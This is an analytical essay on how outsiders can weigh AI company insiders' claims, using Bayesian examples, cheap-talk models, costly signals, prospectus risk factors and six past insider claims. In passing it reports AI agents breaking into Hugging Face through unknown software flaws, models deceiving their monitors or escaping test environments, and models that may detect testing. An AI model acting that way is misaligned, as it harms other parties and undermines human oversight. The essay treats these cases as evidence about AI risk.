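The weight of silence depends on how likely a person with the evidence would have been to show it. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 0.5 probability that strong evidence exists, and then sees none. People without the evidence can't show it, so they are always silent. If people with it would have shown it 90 percent of the time, they are silent 10 percent of the time:

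*P*(evidence exists, given silence) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09

If they would have shown it only 20 percent of the time, the answer is very different:

*P*(evidence exists, given silence) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44

In the first case the outsider should almost rule out that the evidence exists, and in the second he should hardly change his mind. If he thinks the two rates are equally likely, he should expect people with the evidence to show it 55 percent of the time, which puts his probability that it exists at 0.31. A sceptic who says "they would show it" is assuming the higher rate and needs an argument for it.

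An insider who reports evidence without showing it gives outsiders two things to weigh, her word and her failure to back it up. In the earlier example, the employee's report raised the probability that her company has a dangerous model from 0.20 to 0.43. Her failure to show the results bears directly only on whether they exist, which her report had made 0.61 probable. The model is dangerous with probability 0.67 if they exist and 0.05 if they do not. If someone in her position would have shown real results 20 percent of the time, the probability that they exist falls from 0.61 to 0.56, and the danger becomes only slightly less likely:

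*P*(dangerous model) = 0.56 × 0.67 + 0.44 × 0.05 ≈ 0.40

But if she would have shown them 90 percent of the time, the probability that they exist falls to 0.14:

*P*(dangerous model) = 0.14 × 0.67 + 0.86 × 0.05 ≈ 0.14

This is lower than the outsider's estimate before the insider spoke. Outsiders should therefore become more doubtful of a claim when an insider asserts it without proof she could easily have given.

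People who work in AI do not all disclose evidence at the same rate. For most employees, the rate is probably much closer to 20 percent than to 90, because an employee who hands over a test log may lose her job and face a lawsuit. Chief executives risk less by showing a test result, and they can also decide how much of it to show.

### Telling a reason from a pretext

AI developers can defend secrecy by citing trade secrets, the security of their systems, or the danger of helping attackers, and their employees can cite confidentiality agreements. All of these can be valid reasons. An outsider can test them by asking for the least evidence that would support the insider's claim, such as a summary, a single number or a private showing, and asking whether the same reason rules out sharing even that.

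| Reason for withholding | What it can justify keeping back | What the speaker could often still show |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Training methods, data and model design | How often a model failed a safety test |
| Security | Details of the company's own defences | That the defences failed, and how badly |
| Help to attackers | Attack instructions and weaknesses still open to attack | A summary now, and the details after a repair |
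| Confidentiality agreement | What the employee learned at work | Whatever the employer agrees to release |

Saeri and colleagues likewise argue that a company can acknowledge that its AI systems may have security vulnerabilities without describing its defences in any detail. OpenAI went further than an acknowledgement in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), the essay included figures on the company's pretraining progress. Altman said in a post that OpenAI was providing "a lot of transparency".

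The figures don't let outsiders examine the model, but they suggest that commercial secrecy is a weak excuse for publishing no safety figures at all. Rivals would probably learn more from OpenAI's pretraining progress than from how often a model misled its monitors. A company would still need to explain such a figure, because a rate of 5 percent might come from ordinary work or from tests designed to provoke deception.

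A confidentiality agreement explains an employee's silence but not her employer's, because the employer can waive it. A legislator could ask the company to let the employee describe one test. If the company refuses, that isn't evidence against her account and may even support it, since the company has less reason to stop her from describing a test that went well.

A genuine reason for secrecy may also stop applying. Zhu notes in the slides that the commercial cost of disclosure can fall over time, and the threshold for disclosure falls with it. A company that hides a weakness because attackers could use it should be willing to describe the weakness after fixing it. A training method loses most of its value as a secret once competitors have discovered it. If a company still shows nothing after its stated reason no longer applies, outsiders should ask for a new reason and be slower to accept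 it.

Outsiders can compare how a company treats good news and bad news. If it publishes long transcripts of a model behaving well but cites security to withhold every transcript of a model behaving badly, security is probably a pretext. This test is unreliable if the bad transcripts really are more dangerous. For example, a transcript of a model breaking out of a test environment may show others how to do it, which makes it much more useful to an attacker than a transcript of the model staying inside.

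An offer to look at the evidence privately is a stronger test, because a speaker with good reason to keep the evidence from the public has much less reason to keep it from an assessor who will not publish it. Take the case in which silence left the probability that the evidence exists at 0.44. The outsider now proposes that the speaker show the evidence in confidence to a third-party assessor such as METR, and thinks that someone with the evidence would agree 80 percent of the time. If the speaker refuses, the probability falls to about 0.14.

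This calculation applies to someone who wants outsiders to believe in the danger. But a company that wants its model to look safe may turn down an assessor to hide failed tests, so its refusal should make outsiders more concerned.

### Whether the news would have got out

Sometimes outsiders draw conclusions from silence without expecting any particular person to speak. They may think that if an AI company had lost control of a model, the story would have reached the newspapers. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has studied this kind of reasoning, for example in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Such reasoning works well for many ordinary facts. If the president had resigned last week, nearly everyone who follows the news would know.

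Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list Goldberg's five conditions. A source must cover the subject, reliably discover and report news of this kind, and have had enough time to do so. The person must also have heard nothing despite being in a position to hear, which rules out someone who has not looked at the news for a month. Pedersen and Kallestrup argue that when a source covers a subject well enough, having no good evidence for a claim can itself be good evidence that the claim is false. They also agree with Axel Gelfert that news must spread beyond the source that first detects it. At an AI company, news may have to pass from the team that ran a test to a colleague and then to a journalist before the public hears it.

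Leaks from AI companies meet some of these conditions. Journalists follow the companies closely, and insiders talk to journalists and to friends outside. Some events also have outside witnesses. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the victim was another company, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping the attack secret.

The coverage is much less reliable for the results of a test that a small team ran inside one company. AI companies restrict what their staff can see, so most employees may not know about such a test. News of it may also take a long time to come out. IBTimes UK quotes the commentator Andrew Curran, who wrote that the mood among people he knew at the laboratories began to change in June 2026, about five months before the Axios article. This is only his impression, but GPT-4 also stayed secret for months, so a similar delay would not be surprising.

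Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a serious failure has occurred, and that news of a real failure would have a 15 percent chance of leaking in any month. If nothing leaks, the outsider's estimate should fall only to 46 percent after one month, but to 27 percent after six months and 12 percent after a year. "I would have heard by now" is therefore a weak argument about last month's tests, even if leaks are fairly common.

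Counting leaks can't establish the monthly rate, because the count leaves out secrets that were kept. A better method would be to list things that companies eventually admitted and check how many had leaked first, though this would still leave out whatever they never admitted.

Leaks, like those in the Axios article, may also be more likely to reveal insiders' conclusions than their evidence. Employees run less risk of exposure by describing their fears than by copying a document. The absence of leaked test logs is therefore poor evidence that the logs do not exist.

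A company that had found a reliable way to control its strongest models would have good reason to announce it, and could do so without explaining the method. When Axios asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their employees' fears, neither company claimed in its printed reply to have found such a way, which is fairly good evidence that neither had.

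## How incentives change the weight of a claim

Outsiders can learn from what a company leaves out of a statement because they know what it would have liked to announce. They also need to know what insiders want when they weigh what insiders do say. Some critics think outsiders should stop deferring to insiders because insiders have so much to gain and so little private knowledge.

### The case for discounting

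*Is AI progress slowing down?*, a December 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, argues that industry leaders who suddenly changed their minds about how AI would progress had never been much better informed than anyone else. They had long given assurances that bigger models, trained on more data, would keep bringing progress. After news organisations reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all having trouble with their next models, many of these leaders said that progress would come instead from letting models do more computation while answering a question.

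Narayanan and colleagues consider two reasons for giving insiders extra weight. One is that insiders have seen unreleased models. They reply that this puts insiders ahead by a few months at most, because many companies are close to the state of the art and some publish a lot of their work. A lead that short, they argue, hardly matters to a forecast about the next three years. They add that people overestimate what companies know about safety. Insiders had hinted for years that outsiders would be worried if they knew more, but the whistleblowers who later came forward mostly relied on the same speculation as everyone else. In a footnote, Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that the whistleblowers did reveal new facts about OpenAI's safety procedures.

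The other reason to defer to insiders is their technical expertise. The essay argues that universities have as much of it as companies do, and that forecasting AI takes little expertise because it mostly means extending simple trends. It also argues that business and social factors matter at least as much as technology. It concludes that both reasons for deference are weak, while the reason for doubt is strong because insiders gain commercially from what they say and have often said what suited them.

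In a 2024 blog post, the programmer Simon Willison called the essay the most insightful he had seen on AI in a long time. The essay reflects the time it was written, and some of its premises have held up better than others.

Two days after the essay appeared, OpenAI announced o3, a model that made large gains on very difficult technical benchmarks. *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* notes that several major news outlets were still running headlines about a slowdown the next day. The essay had said that it was too early to declare the old method dead and that the new one might bring rapid gains in the short term, but the announcement was awkward for anyone who had read the essay as a prediction that progress would stall.

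The claim about a few months' advantage also holds up fairly well, since Buck's later estimate was 2.5 months. But that claim was about long-range forecasts. Many disputes in 2026 are about what unreleased models can do now, and a few months' advantage may be decisive in those.

The premise that companies have little private knowledge about safety has held up least well. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through previously unknown software flaws, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. OpenAI's logs of what the agents did are evidence about safety that nobody could have obtained from public models. Kapoor and Narayanan, who co-wrote the essay, have moved some way on this. In 2026, in *AI as Normal Technology*, they warned against dismissing companies' own tests of agents on long tasks as puffery.

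The essay advises people to stop deferring to insiders' predictions about technology, especially about its effects on society. It gives much less reason to doubt an engineer's account of what a model did last week.

### Interests as one test among five

Goldman's *Experts* (2001) gives five tests for choosing between experts. The essay relies on two of them, interests and past record, and plays down a third, credentials. Goldman's test of interests is more limited than the essay's. He says a novice should trust the unbiased expert more if she has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and no other basis for preferring either.

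Disputes about AI rarely meet these conditions. The insider has seen evidence that the outsider has not, which is another reason to prefer the insider's view. Outsiders are often biased too. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, sell a book called *AI Snake Oil*. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero (2016) asks what a novice should do when every available expert may have interests of their own, and suggests that this is the usual situation.

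A novice can ask which claims a speaker's interests make unreliable. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the reports on research funded by non-profit organisations, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 percent when drug companies funded the research.

Suppose that both groups tested equally good drugs, that the non-profit reports were always right, and that the company-funded ones never condemned a good drug. Then 62 percent of the drugs are good, but 95 percent escape criticism in company-funded reports. A reader who learns that a company-funded report did not criticise a drug should raise her confidence that the drug is good from 62 percent to only 65. If the report did criticise the drug, she could be certain that it was bad. These assumptions probably exaggerate the effect of funding, because companies may pay for trials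 only of drugs that already look promising. Still, the reader would be wrong to ignore company-funded research, because its criticisms are as reliable as those in non-profit reports.

### What a biased speaker can still convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from a biased speaker's cheap talk. In the simplest version of their model, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the speaker knows the number. The speaker says something, and the listener then estimates the number. The listener wants the estimate to be correct, while the speaker wants it to be too high by a fixed amount, called the bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the estimate and the one they wanted, and each knows what the other wants.

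Suppose a number represents how dangerous a model is, and an employee wants the public to believe that number is 0.1 higher than it is. She cannot credibly state the exact number. If an outsider believed whatever she said, she would say 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. He would expect this and subtract 0.1, so she would say 0.7, and so on.

But she can credibly say whether the number is above or below a certain cutoff, *x*. If she says "below", the outsider's best estimate is the middle of the lower range, *x*/2. If she says "above", it is the middle of the upper range, (1 + *x*)/2. When the truth is exactly at the cutoff, she must find the two messages equally good, or she would misreport numbers close to it. The estimate she wants, which is *x* plus the bias *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two:

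*x* + *b* = ½ × [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2]

*x* = ½ − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. The outsider will estimate 0.15 if she says "below 0.3" and 0.65 if she says "above 0.3". Suppose the truth is 0.2, so she would like him to believe 0.3. The only lie available would raise his estimate to 0.65, which is much too high for her, so she tells the truth and accepts 0.15, which is only a little too low.

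Her two messages are crude, but they cut the outsider's average squared error from about 0.083 to 0.031, a reduction of 63 percent.

A smaller bias allows more precise messages. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) derives the general condition, which implies that three messages are credible only if the bias is below 1/12 (about 0.083). At a bias of 0.05, the employee could credibly say whether the number was below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the cutoff falls to zero or lower, so nothing she says is credible.

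The outsider also learns more from one message than from the other. At a bias of 0.2, the cutoff is 0.1, so an alarming message raises the outsider's estimate only from 0.50 to 0.55, while a reassuring one lowers it to 0.05. In Dean's version, the speaker wants the estimate to be too low, as a company selling the model might. At a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.7, so the outsider learns more from a warning than from reassurance. In both versions, the outsider learns most from the message that goes against the speaker's bias, as when a sales director admits that the product is dangerous or a campaigner for a pause says that a new model is harmless.

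In the model, the speaker wants to mislead people by a limited amount. Some speakers want the same response whatever the truth is, and *Cheap Talk* (Sobel 2007) shows that what they say conveys no information. One example is a founder who wants the highest possible valuation, however good or bad the company's AI systems are.

Even such a founder may be able to make credible comparisons. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, describes a seller with two products who doesn't care which one a customer buys, and a customer who will buy one at most. Praise for both would be worthless, but the seller can credibly say which is better, and in Wolitzky's example this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a founder might be believable about whether cyberattacks or biological weapons are the more serious danger, even if nobody should believe the founder about how dangerous AI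 is. Wolitzky doubts how robust such results are, because a slight preference for one answer could determine what the speaker says, and a founder who also sells cybersecurity products would have more than a slight preference for saying cyberattacks.

Another outcome, which economists call babbling, is always possible. The listener ignores everything the speaker says, and the speaker, knowing this, has no reason to say anything informative. People who refuse on principle to listen to insiders are trying to bring about this outcome. Sobel describes versions of the model in which lying carries a small penalty. With a bias as small as 0.1, and some technical assumptions, babbling is then no longer stable. Lying about an AI company's models probably carries some penalty, since colleagues will know and the truth may come out.

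### Which way each speaker leans

To adjust for an insider's incentives, an outsider has to know in which direction they bias the insider's claims. That direction may differ between claims about how powerful AI is and claims about how dangerous it is.

| Speaker | Likely bias about how powerful AI is | Likely bias about how dangerous AI is |
|---|---|---|
| Executive raising capital | Upward | Downward for the company's own products, less clear for AI in general |
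| Company resisting regulation | Downward to officials, upward to investors | Downward |
| Company that gains from rules on rivals | Upward | Upward, especially for rivals' models |
| Employee with equity | Upward | Downward until the shares can be sold |
| Anonymous source | Unknown to the reader | Unknown to the reader |
| Former employee | Depends on shares still held and on the new job | Upward if the new career depends on warnings, downward if shares remain |

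The simplest bias about capabilities is that of an executive who needs investors and so has reason to overstate them. The bias can reverse when the executive changes jobs, and Narayanan and colleagues give Ilya Sutskever as an example. While he was at OpenAI, which needed money to build bigger models, he had reason to say that bigger models would keep getting better. He later headed a start-up with far less capital than its competitors, and then had reason to say that size was no longer enough. He may have believed both statements, but an outsider who remembered only his time at OpenAI would have given the second one more weight instead of less.

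A company resisting regulation wants investors to think that its models will transform the economy and officials to think that they are ordinary software. Outsiders can compare what it tells each group. If the company tells officials that a model is too weak to need testing but describes the same model as revolutionary in its prospectus, at least one of the statements is suspect.

Rules can also help the companies that propose them. A large developer can afford testing and legal costs that would ruin a small one, so it may gain by exaggerating the danger. Whether it gains depends on what it proposes. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing would probably apply in practice only to the few most capable models, so it would mainly burden companies like his, whereas a ban on releasing models that anyone can download would burden his competitors.

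Employees' shares give them much the same interests as their employer. An employee who says that training should stop is therefore speaking against her financial interest, unless she has already sold her shares. That interest may be weaker than it looks if she thinks a serious accident would make the shares worthless.

Readers of an anonymous claim usually can't work out the speaker's bias. Anonymity makes honesty easier because it protects a source from her employer and denies her any fame, but it also means she faces no consequences if she is wrong. She might work on a safety team that is competing for computing power with the team whose model she describes. The journalist knows who she is and could report whether she holds shares or whether her team would benefit. Mills's use of multiple sources helps somewhat, because they are unlikely to all have the same interest in alarming the public.

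### Whether warnings of danger are marketing

Critics who call AI companies' warnings marketing argue that the warnings serve the companies' interests, even though they sound like confessions. A company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. This may convince investors that the technology is hugely important, attract talented engineers, and persuade legislators that only a few responsible companies should be allowed to build it.

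Anthropic has built its reputation on safety, and Amodei told Fortune that companies want to buy models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). The prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, warned of catastrophe and also suggested that the company was best placed to deal with the danger, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

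The reply is that warnings invite regulation and put customers off. Trevor Noren, of the investment research firm Sage Road Research, told the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models raise doubts about whether AI companies can keep growing, and that retail investors had every reason to question that growth (*Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026). In practice, it is hard to tell how much warnings hurt a company. After years of public warnings, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, about twice its valuation in the previous funding round. Its revenue had grown twelvefold in 2025, so investors may have disliked the warnings and bought anyway.

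The charge that warnings from AI companies are advertising is plausible for general warnings about the future of AI, but much less plausible for admissions of specific failures in a company's own products. Both sides tend to treat all warnings alike. A company can attract customers by saying that its models are safer than its rivals' in a dangerous industry. Saying that it cannot reliably control its newest model would not help it win over a bank that is deciding whether to let the model handle its accounts. OpenAI could hardly have hoped to gain customers by acknowledging that its agents had attacked another company.

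A danger may be real even if a company warns about it for commercial reasons. If the company would issue the same warning whether or not its models were dangerous, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind. Becoming less worried about AI because a warning is good for business is the same kind of mistake as becoming more worried because the warning is frightening.

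### What a sacrifice proves

Insiders can show that they mean what they say by giving something up. This sacrifice, called a costly signal, is convincing only if it would be worth making for someone who believes the claim but not for someone who doesn't.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI on how society should manage advanced AI, resigned in April 2024. He refused to sign an agreement that would have stopped him criticising the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares he estimated at about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' vested shares, so he kept his. His refusal is still strong evidence that he was sincere, because he expected to lose the shares when he made it, and hardly anyone would risk so much for a belief they were only pretending to hold.

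In the earlier worked example, a sacrifice reduces the part of the false-report rate that comes from lying, but not the part that comes from honest mistakes. Even certainty that an insider is sincere can therefore be weak evidence that the danger is real. Suppose an outsider gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that a company has a dangerous model. She thinks 60 percent of the company's well-informed employees would sincerely believe in the danger if it were real, and 40 percent if it were not. If she then learns for certain that one of them, chosen at random, is sincerely worried, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and her probability rises only to 0.27.

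In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. The signatories asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to provide anonymous channels for raising concerns, and not to punish people who go public when those channels fail. The named signatories risked their relations with a small group of employers, and the anonymous ones risked being found out. Their signatures are therefore good evidence that they thought employees could not speak freely. The letter presented no test results, so it is weaker evidence about what the employees would have said if free to speak.

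If companies granted these requests, employees would risk less by speaking out, so each warning would be weaker evidence of the speaker's sincerity. Outsiders would still gain, because employees could describe what they had seen, which is much more useful than proof that they are worried.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 resembles Kokotajlo's. He warned that AI could kill everyone, and NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. Anthropic was about to go public, so he may have given up a great deal of money. His sincerity is hard to doubt, but people can leave jobs for several reasons at once, and a well-publicised resignation can lead to other work.

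A single resignation is also weak evidence of danger at a large company, because with so many employees, someone may well resign in protest even if the models are safe. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of resigning in protest during the year if its models are dangerous and a 1 in 2,000 chance if they are not. If employees decide independently, at least one will almost certainly resign in the first case, but the chance is still 92 percent in the second. The likelihood ratio for at least one resignation is therefore only about 1.1. The number of resignations is much more informative, since an outsider should expect about ten in the first case and two or three in the second.

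Someone who calls for everyone to slow down risks less than someone who resigns. When Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, Altman and Elon Musk echoed him, according to the Los Angeles Times. If every company slowed down together, none would lose ground, so an executive could support the idea without expecting to lose much. Signatures on the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, another appeal about the speed of development, have to be judged by what each signer put at risk. An employee whose chief executive is already asking for the same thing risks little by signing, while the risk is greater for an employee of a company that opposes any slowdown, or for anyone who promises to resign if nothing changes.

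A company that acts alone gives a stronger signal. In late September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did badly in safety evaluations, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI still had not released it in November. The company gave up sales and let competitors catch up, so it presumably believed that releasing the model would have been worse, though it is unclear for whom. A model that ignores its instructions could bring lawsuits and lost contracts without threatening humanity, and after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had particular reason to avoid another scandal.

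Companies also hold models back for reasons unrelated to safety. When AI developers failed to release larger models in 2024, Narayanan and colleagues suggested that the training runs might have had technical problems, or that the models were too unimpressive to sell. A company with a disappointing model could avoid embarrassment by calling it dangerous. The sign of this would be that the company never released the model and stopped using it internally.

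### Warnings with legal liability

Anthropic's prospectus contains the most formal warnings any AI company has given. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors among its 335 pages. The risk factors include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misuse advanced AI systems or give them too much autonomy. Investors can sue a company over a prospectus that misleads them, so these warnings carry much more weight than statements with no legal consequences.

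But companies are liable mainly for the risks they leave out. A company may have to compensate investors who lose money when a serious risk it didn't disclose materialises, but it has little to fear from listing a risk that never does. This encourages companies to mention every danger they can think of, and Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly do so (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A warning in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence that the company's executives expect the danger.

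The comparison with other companies is more useful, since they face the same law. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, devoted about 38 pages to risk factors in its own prospectus. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns AI Could Pose 'Existential Risks to Humanity'* adds that few companies, if any, have warned investors that their technology could contribute to human extinction. So Anthropic went well beyond the usual list, perhaps because its executives are more worried than SpaceX's, because a company known for its warnings would look evasive if it left them out, or because its lawyers are more cautious.

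Statements about the present are better evidence than statements about what might happen. Anthropic told investors that its models' possible awareness of being tested "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The company would have liked to say the opposite, and it could get into trouble if the statement were false. Outsiders can therefore rely on this admission more than on statements that AI "could" cause a catastrophe.

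How a company uses its resources is also evidence of what it believes. Anthropic said in September that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research during a sample week in July went to safety work, according to Hindustan Times. A sceptic can fairly ask why a company that fears for humanity devotes so little of its scarcest resource to preventing the danger. The company could answer that safety research may need skilled people more than computing power, or that falling behind its competitors might cause it to lose its influence over how the industry behaves. Both answers are reasonable, but a company with weaker convictions would give them too.

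### Honest mistakes

At best, all these signals can show that insiders are sincere. Goldman notes that interests can distort what experts believe as well as what they say, making their opinions less accurate "even if sincere". Motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion they want without noticing, can affect insiders in either direction. An engineer with valuable shares may find it easy to believe that the latest safety problem is fixable, while a colleague who has spent ten years preparing for dangerous AI may be quick to conclude that it has arrived. Either of them would find it even harder to admit being wrong after making a large sacrifice for the belief.

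Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts are open to much the same cognitive biases as novices. Narayanan and colleagues think people in the industry live in a bubble and believe their own hype. If they are right, sceptics should stop accusing executives of lying, because an executive who believes the hype would pass any test of honesty.

Goldman worries most about a bias that affects a whole research group, because outsiders can hardly detect it. Members of a group that competes for money and recognition may get used to exaggerating the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders. AI companies mostly attract people who already expect AI to be powerful, and those who decide it is too dangerous to build sometimes leave. Those who remain depend on each other for promotion and friendship, and someone who doubts what all her colleagues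 believe may keep quiet or start to distrust her own judgement.

Agreement within such a group may be very weak evidence. A colleague who only repeats what a leader says adds no evidence, and Goldman shows that the same is true of a colleague who agrees only some of the time, if she is as likely to agree when the leader is wrong as when he is right. Suppose a respected scientist at an AI company concludes that a model is deceiving its monitors. If a colleague would accept this conclusion 80 percent of the time whether or not it is true, her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. If she would accept it 80 percent of the time when it is true and 40 percent of the time when it is false, the ratio is 2.

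Sacrifices can also mislead outsiders about opinion within a company. An employee who thinks the danger is real can prove her sincerity by resigning, but one who thinks it is exaggerated has no similar way to prove hers. She stays and keeps her shares, and outsiders can't distinguish her from someone who stays for the money. If they give weight only to insiders who have made sacrifices, they will hear mostly from those who are alarmed.

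Goldman describes two ways a second expert's agreement can carry weight of its own. The second expert may have reached her view separately, for instance by running a different experiment, or she may have tested the first expert's reasons against objections he had missed and found that none succeeded. An outsider can ask about both. If a team says that its model deceived the people monitoring it, a legislator might ask which innocent explanation the team tried hardest to confirm, and whether the person who tried had hoped to find one.

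## How earlier insider claims turned out

The last of Goldman's five tests is an expert's past record. Claims based on private evidence are hard to check at the time, but the evidence often comes out later, when the company releases the model or someone else tests it. Enough has come out to check six claims that insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic made between November 2023 and April 2026. Most were based on something real, though often not quite what listeners thought at the time.

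### Q* and the letter to OpenAI's board

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, and he returned a few days later. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) then reported, citing two unnamed people, that several of the company's researchers had written to the board before the dismissal to warn of a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The two people called the letter a key development before the dismissal. Fortune (2023) added that OpenAI had acknowledged, in an internal email, a project called Q*, which some staff thought might be a breakthrough. Q* reportedly did very well on basic mathematics tests. The public did not see the letter, the system or the test results.

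Altman had already given a hint at a conference on 16 November, the day before his dismissal. According to The Decoder, he said he had been in the room four times in OpenAI's history when the team pushed back "the veil of ignorance".

In September 2024, ten months after the Reuters report, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Buck treats o1 as the result of Q*. o1 was much better than earlier models at mathematics, so the researchers were right that OpenAI had found something important. Outsiders who dismissed Q* because the reported tests were easy had misjudged it.

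The researchers' warning that the discovery could threaten humanity is harder to judge, because they did not say when or how. OpenAI rated o1 a medium risk and nothing terrible followed its release, but that does not prove the warning wrong. The company built its later models on the same approach, and some of them broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

The part of the Q* story that has held up worst is its account of Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI summarised a law firm's review, which found that the board had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about the safety of the company's products. OpenAI commissioned that review and never published it in full, so it is not conclusive. The story, which came out in November 2023, combined claims about an invention, a danger and a boardroom quarrel, and the few people behind it were not equally reliable on all three.

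### OpenAI's score for o3

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1. Mark Chen, a senior research executive, said that every model then available scored below 2 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. o3 had scored more than 25 percent in OpenAI's own tests, using a great deal of computation. Nobody outside OpenAI could try the model at that setting.

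*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI, the research institute that created FrontierMath, tested the released o3 and published its result on 18 April 2025. The model scored about 10 percent. It took outsiders four months to learn that the model they could use was much weaker than the announcement suggested.

OpenAI probably did not make the number up. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computation or better supporting software, or that the two tests might have covered different problems. One version of FrontierMath had 180 problems and a later one had 290. BusinessGhana reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which matched Epoch's. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and products.

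Outsiders who took the headline at face value expected two and a half times the actual score, while those who dismissed it and still expected 2 percent were too low by a factor of five. Discounting the claim by about half would have given a fairly accurate estimate, but few people could have known that in December.

OpenAI was more closely connected with the test than most listeners realised. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and could see the questions and solutions for all but 50. The Decoder reports that most of the mathematicians who wrote problems believed only Epoch would use their work, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said the institute should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership. If OpenAI kept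 its promise, its access to the problems did little to inflate the score, but outsiders have only the companies' word that the promise was kept.

### Two claims about mathematics

On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Three former medallists marked the answers for OpenAI and gave the model 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI published the proofs but withheld the model and most details of how it worked.

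Mathematicians could therefore check the proofs at once, but not whether the model had kept to the contest's time limit and worked without help. Two days later Google DeepMind announced that one of its models had also scored 35, as graded by the olympiad's official markers. This made OpenAI's claim much easier to believe, because a competitor with good reason to be sceptical had achieved the same score on the same problems, although it did not prove anything about OpenAI's model.

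OpenAI staff made a much less accurate claim three months later. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, replied that his site listed a problem as open if he personally knew of no solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found the answers in existing papers. Weil deleted his post.

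Almost everything relevant to the Erdős claim was public. GPT-5 had been on sale since August, the problems were on a public website, and the solutions were in published papers. Because Bloom needed no help from OpenAI, the correction took only days. OpenAI's staff knew their model well, but the claim depended on what mathematicians had already proved, and the staff had no special knowledge of that. Unreleased models were producing new proofs by the following year, so the correction did not mean that such discoveries were far off.

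### Amodei's forecast about code

On 10 March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He presented this as an extension of what Anthropic was already finding, but he gave no figure for the share of code AI was writing at the time and did not say whose code he meant.

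Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked the forecast a little over seven months later. It counted only Anthropic, which made the forecast as easy to meet as possible. It estimated that AI was writing about half of the code that staff merged into the company's shared systems. Some teams, but not most, had reached 90 percent. Including throwaway scripts, the company's total might be closer to 90 percent than to 50.

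*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, 14 months after the forecast. If the share had passed 90 percent, Anthropic would probably have said so. Fortune (2026) judged in January that the forecast had largely come true at Anthropic, but put the share of AI-written code at 20 to 40 percent in most other firms. Fortune also gave the forecast's deadline as six to nine months, which is longer than the one Amodei gave.

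Amodei's forecast was wrong about the date, probably by at least eight months even for Anthropic, but right about the direction. Anthropic says that Claude wrote only a few percent of its merged code before February 2025, and anyone who expected that share to stay roughly the same was much further off than Amodei.

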